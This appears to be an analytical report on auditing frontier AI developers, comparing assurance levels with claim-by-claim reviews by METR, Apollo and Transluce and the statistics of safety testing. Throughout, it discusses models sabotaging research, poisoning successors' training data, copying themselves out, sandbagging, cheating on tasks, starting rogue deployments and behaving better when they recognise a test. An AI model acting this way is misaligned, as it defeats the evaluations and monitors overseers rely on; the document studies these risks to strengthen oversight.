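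The January paper specifies much more about deception by the developer than about deception by the model. According to the paper, AI systems were expected to need at least a few more months before they could carry out very sophisticated schemes to undermine an audit, and auditors would eventually need techniques to rule this out. AAL-3 includes extensive research into how the models work internally, but an auditor who can see every number inside a model may still not be able to tell whether it is hiding something. After several years at AAL-3, an auditor could have strong evidence that the developer hid nothing but much weaker evidence that the model hid nothing.

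### One claim at two levels

A developer might claim that its filter blocks at least 95 per cent of the requests for help with biological weapons in its test set and protects every product that uses the model.

At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks and an API. With the filter off, the model answers many of the requests, so the filter is clearly doing something. With the filter on, it blocks 388 of the 400 requests, or 97 per cent. The auditor also tries some new wordings and finds no obvious way through. For the part about every product, it has a list of products and a signed statement from the head of safety. Its conclusion could read:

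> In three weeks of testing through the API, we found no evidence that the filter blocks less than 95 per cent of the requests in the developer's test set. We did not test individual products. We relied on the developer's statement that the filter protects all of them.

At AAL-2, the auditor has four months. It repeats the test and reads the developer's original logs, which show that management did not simply report its best result. It then asks each product team how its product connects to the model, and sends the same 400 requests through ordinary customer accounts. The chatbot blocks 388 of them, but a product for business customers blocks only 328, or 82 per cent. An engineer explains that the team went back to an older, faster filter in July, and the release records confirm it. This time the conclusion could read:

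> The filter blocked 97 per cent of the test requests in the API and the chatbot. In the business product it blocked 82 per cent, because staff had installed an older version. The developer's claim is not accurate for every product.

The AAL-1 conclusion was true, and the auditor disclosed what it hadn't checked, but a director who skipped the last two sentences would still have formed a false belief about the business product. The AAL-2 auditor, even after four months of careful work on the listed products, could also have missed an unfiltered version made for one large customer if the developer had left it off the product list.

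### Which developers should have which level

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. The recommendations are mainly for developers that keep their model weights private.

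| Level | Recommended for | When it could be ready, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | All frontier developers | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The most advanced developers | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Pilots at the leading companies | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Later pilots at the leading companies | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

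The dates are estimates of when auditors could do the work, not deadlines for developers. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment starting soon. The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain.

The recommended minimum, AAL-1, fits badly with the argument for auditing whole companies, because an AAL-1 auditor examines only one system and could easily miss a riskier internal model or poor protection of the weights. The authors reply that such an audit is still better evidence than a developer's assessment of itself, and that the effort should match the risk. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and warn that asking for more than auditors can deliver would encourage them to cut corners. These are good reasons to start at AAL-1, but an AAL-1 report does not give a board the company-wide audit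 the authors recommend.

### How the scale compares with limited and reasonable assurance

The professional grades describe how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains when the auditor has finished. AALs are also meant to express confidence, but each level is defined largely by its access, duration and methods, and the same methods can leave very different amounts of risk.

Suppose an AAL-2 auditor examines two claims, each with a 20 per cent chance of being materially wrong. One is that staff completed every step of a release checklist. The records are good, so the auditor would miss an error only 5 per cent of the time, and the engagement risk is 1 per cent (0.20 × 0.05). The other is that the model did not sandbag on its tests. If the auditor would miss sandbagging 60 per cent of the time, the engagement risk is 12 per cent (0.20 × 0.60). An accountant might give reasonable assurance on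 the checklist but not on sandbagging, even though both conclusions would come from an AAL-2 audit.

The professional grades have the opposite weakness. A director who reads "reasonable assurance" cannot tell whether the auditor saw the inside of a model or only the company's paperwork. An auditor could use both scales in one report, for example by giving reasonable assurance that staff followed the release rules and adding that it had AAL-2 access.

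The word "limited" would be confusing in such a report because it means different things in accounting and at AAL-1. An accountant giving limited assurance can't base a conclusion on management's statements alone. At AAL-1, "limited" refers to a short look at one system, in which the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. The authors concede that some AAL-1 engagements would not count as audits under the standards of other fields. In the filter example, an accountant could not have given limited assurance on the whole claim, because the only evidence about the individual products came from management.

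The labels higher up the scale don't match accounting usage either. AAL-2, labelled "moderate", is equated with reasonable assurance, which accountants regard as a high level of assurance. AAL-3, labelled "high", is meant to go beyond that. An auditor writing for directors who are used to financial reports would do better to give the AAL number and leave out the adjective.

The scales also differ in the time they cover. A professional conclusion covers a fixed past period, whereas under the proposal an AI audit's certification would stay valid only while the facts behind it hold, and would drop automatically when the developer makes a material change. The proposal acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how big a change has to be to count as material.

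### Whether anyone has used the levels

No auditor appears to have published a report that states an AAL. The paper's main example of an AAL-1 audit is METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. It also read an unredacted document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. METR did not assign the level itself, because it did this work in 2025, before the levels were published.

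Kahn described the first level, AAL-1, as similar to the outside evaluations that developers already commission, but some of those evaluations may fall short of it. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, while an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. The paper reported that outside testers often work under severe time pressure and sometimes get only days.

The lack of published examples leaves open whether two auditors with the same access would reach the same conclusion. The paper proposes measuring this and calls for funders to pay for regular public reports on audit quality. Until someone measures it, the claim that higher levels give more reliable conclusions is plausible but untested.

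### Whether AAL-3 and AAL-4 are possible yet

In January the authors judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible. The hardest problem is completeness, because an auditor at these levels has to know that it has seen everything that matters. An employee could, for example, carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick without the auditor knowing.

One proposed method is compute accounting, in which auditors track how a company used its chips and look for gaps large enough to conceal a training run. This requires trustworthy records, including ways to prove that a given run produced a given model. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, since they let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried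 out software that lets an outsider test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

The authors reply that pilots don't have to wait for this technology. Developers could vet auditors and let them work inside the company with at least as much access as ordinary employees, much as US supervisors work inside the largest banks and nuclear plants. Developers could also reward employees who report something the auditors missed. The authors expect these methods to support early AAL-3 pilots, although some would be too labour-intensive to use everywhere.

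This is a fair reply for much of AAL-3. A willing developer could already let auditors sit in on its release decisions. But to catch an undisclosed training run, auditors would need computing records that the developer can't falsify, and colleagues who sit nearby are only a partial substitute. If a company claims an AAL-3 audit in 2027, its directors should ask about those records first.

### What a single number can hide

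Each level combines several conditions, and an audit can meet some without meeting the others. Suppose a developer gives its auditor six months, every document it asks for and interviews with 40 employees, but allows it to test the models only through an API. The work on the organisation would reach AAL-2, but the work on the models would reach only AAL-1. The level descriptions include no rule for grading such an audit. If the report gives it AAL-2 overall, a reader could easily assume that the auditor had used some access to the models' inner workings to look for sandbagging.

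Even the first two levels are not clearly separated. At AAL-1 the auditor is supposed to have black-box access, which means it sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. But AAL-1 also lets the auditor see the model's reasoning and the raw scores used to select its words, and the framework's own glossary classes both as grey-box access, which belongs to AAL-2. Two careful auditors could therefore assign different levels to the same work.

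The paper responds that the number should never appear alone. It calls for each report to state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, including any refusal of access by the developer. The report should also give the auditor's reasoning and reservations. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The paper describes the levels as an initial vocabulary and calls for an oversight body, like the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, to define them more rigorously. Brundage likewise wrote that the paper offers "only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail.

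That works for a director who reads the full report, but less well for a customer who sees "AAL-2 audited" in a sales presentation. The oversight body could require auditors to report the lowest level that any part of the work reached, which would prevent exaggeration but hide the stronger parts. Or it could have them give separate levels for the models, the hardware, information security and management. Readers could then see where the audit was weak, but the company would no longer have one overall grade.

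## The case for reporting on separate claims with no overall grade

An auditor that gives separate levels for the models, the hardware and the management could also leave out an overall level. For each claim, it would state what evidence it saw, what it concluded and what it could not assess. Three organisations that examine frontier AI developers report this way or plan something similar: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

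None of them argues against overall grades in these reports and plans, so the view is an inference from how they write. The inference is strongest for METR, which has published several such reviews, and weakest for Transluce, which has promised to disclose its methods and limits but has not said how it will arrange its findings. The grade may also be missing simply because all three call this work reviews or assessments rather than audits, and an organisation that doesn't claim to be auditing has no professional duty to state a level of assurance.

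### How METR reviews a risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR reviews the argument piece by piece. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and its *Updates* page lists four more, all from 2026.

The March review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), shows the form most clearly. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and the risk of sabotage, meaning that the model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. It also made four general claims about why sabotage was unlikely. METR asked three questions about each part of the argument:

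- Did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly?
- Does the reasoning support the claim?
- Does METR agree with the claim, given the evidence in the report and from elsewhere?

METR rated evidence and reasoning as "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" or "critical issue(s)". A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain but does not overturn the report's main conclusion. A critical issue would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. These labels measure flaws in an argument, so they are not significance ratings.

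METR graded 15 claims separately. It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It also found significant issues in the reasoning behind seven of the 15. It did not combine these grades into a score for the report or the company, and it did not assign a level of assurance to its own work.

METR's tables give only the marks, with the evidence and limits in the surrounding text. For Anthropic's main conclusion and its four general claims, they fit together like this:

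| Claim | Evidence METR saw | Conclusion | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe that the model's misaligned actions substantially enable is very low but not negligible. | The unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions, METR's own tests, and weeks of public use without a major incident | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning | METR would be less confident without the weeks of public use. |
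| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. | Private details of changes in training, and results of a scan for training tasks that reward seeking power | Agree | The model may differ too much from the previous one for the older model's behaviour to be strong evidence. |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals. | Published test results, and private details of problems with one experiment | Agree | Anthropic did not say how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence. |
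| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Anthropic's test scenarios, and examples of misbehaviour from several sources | Uncertain | The model may recognise that the scenarios are artificial. |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards. | A survey of 16 employees, and early METR results on an earlier model | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning | Anthropic did not directly measure hidden reasoning while pushing the model to do its best. |

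A director who read only the top row would learn that METR agreed with Anthropic, but would miss the doubt recorded in the fourth row. Anthropic's assessment found no dangerous goals, but METR was not sure that the assessment could have found them if the model had tried to hide them.

Listing the issues separately also gives the developer something specific to fix. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and listed the removed issues, so readers can see what changed.

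### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's next review is a better argument against a single grade. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development, in which AI systems do scientific work without people. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

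Most of that evidence came from the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand.

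Five employees had first given higher answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March METR understood that all five had changed their minds, but by May it had learned that one never directly answered the question, and it asked for a correction. METR expected Anthropic to make the change and wrote an updated review on that basis, but METR (2026) recommended that people read the original. Readers can follow this correction because METR described the survey and how it affected the conclusion. If the March review had contained only a grade, nobody outside the two organisations could have worked out whether the missing answer mattered.

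METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any risky field of science.

A single grade could describe the conclusion or the argument, but not both. A good grade for the conclusion would hide the weak survey, and a poor grade for the argument would suggest that the model was dangerous. The difference matters to a board because months of public use can support a conclusion about a model already on sale, but not about the next one before release. To decide whether to release the next model, directors would have to rely on the developer's methods, which METR found inadequate.

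METR gave another two-part answer in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Directors who saw no need to act on the risk that month might still want to know why the models had perhaps already crossed the threshold.

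### The assessments under way at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, carry out embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted several of the plans at length in his AI newsletter (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Apollo's plan comes closest to a report on separate claims. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will examine four claims:

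1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess. Apollo can also explain how any redactions by OpenAI affect its conclusions. The published outline has no overall grade, though Apollo has not promised to leave one out.

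METR and OpenAI plan two assessments. One, the alignment assessment, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will choose what to investigate within the access and resources OpenAI has agreed to, and will be able to examine saved versions of the model from the run, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. The first phase covers only this run, so METR could find nothing alarming and still learn little about OpenAI's other models. Readers given only a grade for "OpenAI's alignment" would not see that limit.

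The other assessment will examine OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's announcement refers readers to a proposal for such work that METR published on 14 October. METR and OpenAI had already done one exercise of this kind, in which outside testers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests rather than its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without really doing it). A favourable conclusion would mean that the tests are good at catching such behaviour, not that the models had passed them.

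Transluce says it can't predict exactly what its report will contain, but it intends to state what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions under AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. These disclosures would give readers, in words, much of the information an AAL is supposed to provide. The public report will leave out results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. An overall grade in the public version would therefore leave readers unsure which set of results it described.

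### Why combining the claims loses information

Anyone who combines several conclusions into one grade needs a rule for doing so, and the right rule depends on how the safety case relies on the claims. For example, an auditor might judge that two independent claims are each 80 per cent likely to be true. If the developer's safety case needs both, the chance that it holds is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). If either claim would be enough, the chance is 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). The average is 80 per cent in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

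Claims about an AI model are rarely independent, which makes them harder to combine into an overall grade. In March, METR had reservations about Anthropic's case on three of eight sabotage routes, all because the case relied on an alignment assessment that METR did not think was sensitive enough. Averaging the grades would make this look like three modest problems among eight routes, although a single failure in the assessment could undermine the case on all three.

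Apollo's claims are connected in a similar way. The main evidence that no model attempted subversion during internal use will presumably be that nobody detected an attempt. That evidence is weaker if the reasoning behind subversion is hard to detect. A report that gives both conclusions lets readers discount the first in light of the second, whereas a grade would require them to trust that the auditor had done so.

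Setting out the claims can also reveal that one is missing. METR pointed out that Anthropic's case against sabotage at other AI companies rested on the unstated assumption that no other major developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. METR wanted Anthropic to list this among the claims its assessment depends on, because the case would be substantially weaker if it stopped being true. Another company's decision could make the assumption false without any change at Anthropic. Directors who had only a grade would not know to ask the sales team whether it still held.

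Another reason to avoid a grade is that people can repeat it without its limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) open METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by calling their work "relatively lightweight" and explaining that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. A company could still quote the conclusion without this warning, but anyone who looked up the original would see the omission at once. A grade such as "AAL-1 audited" can be quoted in full and still give readers no sign of the audit's limits.

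The lack of agreed criteria is a more basic difficulty. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five. METR cautioned that it had run the two sets of tests on different infrastructure and had not looked for cheating in the same way. Even if the counts were comparable, there is no agreement on how many cheating runs are too many, or on whether cheating on a programming task is evidence of more dangerous goals. Without reliable criteria, an accountant would have good reason to reject "the model is not dangerously misaligned" as a claim for audit, but METR can still publish the count, its caveats and its opinion.

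The drawback of that freedom is that METR applies its own judgement when it writes "agree", rather than a standard that another reviewer could apply in the same way. Experts can use the published reasoning to challenge that judgement, but most directors would have to take it on trust.

### Comparing reports written in prose

People who prefer grades reply that prose is hard to compare, and METR's reviews support this. In March METR had the unredacted report and the answers to its questions. In October it had only Anthropic's internal report. In November it had what it called "high-access", including extensive non-public data. All three documents have "Review" in the title, so readers have to search the text of each one for differences in access that an assurance level would show at a glance.

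The wording is also hard to compare. METR agreed in May that the risk from automated research was "very low" and in November that it was "low". A director who read both could reasonably wonder whether the risk had grown. The reviews cover different models and different reports by Anthropic, so the difference could reflect a real change in risk or just the wording of the claim under review.

Comparing different developers is harder still, because they make different claims. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight numbered claims, and Apollo will examine four at OpenAI. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The closest claim on Apollo's list is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. A developer could be right about one and wrong about the other, for example if its models were bad at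 deception but nobody was monitoring them.

Even an assessment of several companies need not rank them by safety. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the result as one conclusion about AI companies in general: the AI agents they used internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. That is a serious finding for the industry, but a Google director would not learn from it whether Google was doing better than Meta.

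Some of this can be fixed without an overall grade. METR asked the same three questions in March and May and used the same marks, so a reader can at least see that weak reasoning was a recurring problem. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* pages summarise its tests of new models under fixed headings, "What Apollo assessed" and "Key findings", and Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier OpenAI models. If evaluators agreed on standard fields for access, time, evidence and limits, readers could compare those directly. Comparing the conclusions would also require developers to make some of the same claims, which they have little reason to do voluntarily.

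An AAL wouldn't supply that comparison either, because it grades the examination and not the result.

### Readers who want a short answer

The March review is more than 20 pages long, and few directors will study all of it. People who favour grades warn that busy readers will reduce a report like this to a grade anyway, with less care than the auditor would take. There is some evidence that even attentive readers do this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". That is fair for a heading, but someone who read only the heading would not know which methods METR had questioned or whether the problems mattered. A less careful reader would probably remember only that the risk is low.

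METR seems to accept that readers need a short answer, since it begins its reviews with a summary and usually highlights the main conclusion. Its November summary puts the agreement about risk and the doubt about the threshold in the same sentence. This makes the doubt harder to leave out than if it were in a footnote, although a company's press office could still quote only the agreement.

However, a short sentence like this has no defined strength. "Agree" might mean that METR is almost certain, or only that it leans towards Anthropic's view. Accountants have at least agreed on how much more work reasonable assurance requires than limited assurance. An auditor could use that distinction without grading the whole report, by assigning a level of assurance to each claim that has suitable criteria and enough evidence, and describing the rest in plain words.

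## Whether the evidence can support reasonable assurance

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance on a claim needs enough evidence to affirm it. For claims about how an AI model behaves, most of the evidence comes from tests, and the best possible result is usually that no failures occurred. That result is stronger evidence after 3,000 tests than after 30, but only if the model behaves in the tests as it does in real use.

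### What a clean run of tests can rule out

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agent tries to break out of its permitted workspace in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. The auditor sets the agent some tasks and sees no attempts. If the agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through one task without an attempt is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through n independent tasks is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

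An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would still pass 100 tasks in a row about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 clean tests are poor evidence for the claim. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs so many tasks that this agent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor needs 299 tasks. For 70 per cent confidence, 120 tasks are enough, because the agent's chance of passing can be as high as 30 per cent.

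| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 70% confidence | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 120 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1.2 million | About 3 million |

At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the failure probability p is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, as Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. This shortcut works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, warns against assuming that a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

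The table assumes a perfect score. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure has to plan for 473 tasks instead of 299.

The 95 per cent figure limits the auditor's detection risk to 5 per cent, but it is easily misread as the chance that the developer's claim is true.

The standards attach no percentages to reasonable or limited assurance, so they give no basis for matching the first with 95 per cent and the second with 70 per cent. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from a British accounting body, describes the risk that remains after reasonable assurance only as "acceptably low".

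The auditor and the readers therefore have to decide which failure rate matters. If the developer runs 40,000 agent sessions a quarter, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 400 attempts to break out. A rate of one in a million would mean about a 4 per cent chance of any attempt in the quarter. But ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. If each test lasted an hour and the auditor could run 1,000 at once, the work would take 125 days.

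### Why the calculation breaks down

The formula applies only when trials are independent, each trial has two possible outcomes and the probability of failure is constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Tests of AI models can violate all of these conditions.

An auditor might run 300 tests by writing ten scenarios and repeating each 30 times with small changes in wording. If the agent's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the auditor has only ten independent trials. If all ten are clean, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, whereas 300 clean independent trials would rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

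The scenarios may also leave out the situations in which the agent fails. If 299 clean tests fairly represent 98 per cent of what customers do with the agent, but nobody tested the other 2 per cent, the agent could fail every time in the untested cases. The auditor could then rule out only overall failure rates above about 3 per cent (0.98 × 1% + 2%). Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the auditor knows how much real use the tests missed.

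*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes this problem, which it calls ecological validity, from construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended property at all. For example, an auditor could not tell from a count of break-out attempts whether an agent that never left its workspace was respecting the limits or had not found the way out.

Groups of agents add to the difficulty. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent. Agents that work together are unlikely to be independent, because one can pass a bad instruction or a stolen password to the rest. Testing agents one at a time would never reveal failures that spread this way. An auditor couldn't test every combination, because 1,000 agents form almost 500,000 pairs.

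Even good results can go out of date before the auditor has finished. Anthropic published its system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May (*System Card*, 2026). The system card for its upgrade, Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026), followed 57 days later, less than half the 125 days in the example above. The older results may still be useful, and developers rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic noted, for instance, that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. But an auditor using such a comparison would need evidence that the two models are alike in the ways that matter to the claim.

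### Models that recognise a test

A failure rate also isn't constant if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, in 12 models. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, which included both chats and longer tasks by agents. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript had come from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model had its own set of questions, because a set that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

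The researchers report the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Those figures are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked, because the researchers asked the models directly. The figures also depend on the models having answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's ordinary traffic. The study did not measure whether a model that recognises a test acts differently.

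An auditor can't tell whether a model recognises a test just by reading what it writes about its situation. Anthropic (2026) published results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent three working days testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked whether a single interaction was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5.

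Making the tests more realistic helps, but it may help least on safety-related tasks, where realism matters most. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute told a preview version of Opus 4.5 that it was working inside Anthropic. The model seldom challenged this story outright, but it was less sure the story was true when the task concerned safety.

Looking inside the model isn't yet a reliable solution either. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. They then used the sign to check three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when it would appear. But the sign was an imperfect guide to whether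 the model recognised a test. It appeared in nearly every answer to one set of multiple-choice exam questions and almost never in tasks for agents, so the result is weaker evidence about the agent tests that an auditor would care most about.

Researchers still disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some scenarios after researchers steered it away from mentioning the test. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at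 most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Small average effects would support a claim about everyday behaviour, but they would be weaker evidence for a claim about rare, serious failures, because a model could act normally in almost every test and hold back in the few that matter.

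If the agent recognises 60 per cent of the 299 tests and always behaves well in those, only about 120 tests show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the auditor's confidence falls from 95 to 70 per cent. The auditor could make up for this with more tests if it knew the 60 per cent figure, but it has no reliable way to measure that figure, and more tests would not help if the agent recognised all of them.

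Apollo reached a similar point with Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments and declined to give a formal assessment. An accountant in that position would issue a disclaimer. In their summary, Apollo and Anthropic tell readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

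### Evidence from real use

One way around the problem is to study how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends this in Krywko (2026), *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

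Before a release, developers can take an intermediate approach and rerun past requests with the new model. Anthropic reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests that its staff had made to its coding tool, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. By the rule of three, that would rule out a sabotage rate above about 1 in 3,000 for requests like these, a far stronger claim than 299 invented scenarios could support.

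The calculation assumes that Anthropic would have noticed every case. If its checks caught only half of them, the limit would be about 1 in 1,500. A model might also save sabotage for an opportunity that did not come up in the old requests. AISI acknowledged that its own tests have the same weakness, because a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

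### The dispute over evaluation science

Researchers disagree about how much auditors can rely on such evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results reveal much about behavior outside the tested settings, although he thinks they already count against some fears about current models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, is more pessimistic. She told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

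Conrad Stosz of Transluce answered that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he wouldn't say whether they are sufficient at any given time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AALs, gives a different answer. It accepts that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. But an auditor can still check whether a developer followed its release rules without predicting what the model will do next. The paper suggests periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as filters and settings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also covers a developer's practices as well as its systems.

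Reuel co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper states that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim in it, but it is consistent to think both that behavioural tests are a mess and that release records are worth auditing.

Chiodo's objection applies to the records too. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. His claim is exaggerated for a complete log of sessions, which an auditor can check by computer, but fair for a safety case or the minutes of a release meeting, where the auditor may need to ask people what they meant and what they left out.

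Even if auditors get both, proving that a company followed its rules does not prove that its model is safe. Whether the evidence can support reasonable assurance depends on what the developer is claiming.

### Whether a control existed and ran

Auditors can now give reasonable assurance on many claims about past events, such as that a developer's monitor covered every agent session last quarter or that staff ran every required test before a release. Replacing the model afterward doesn't affect the auditor's conclusion.

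The sampling formula also works much better here. The sessions form a fixed list, the auditor can draw from it at random, and a model that detects the audit can't change how it behaved in past sessions.

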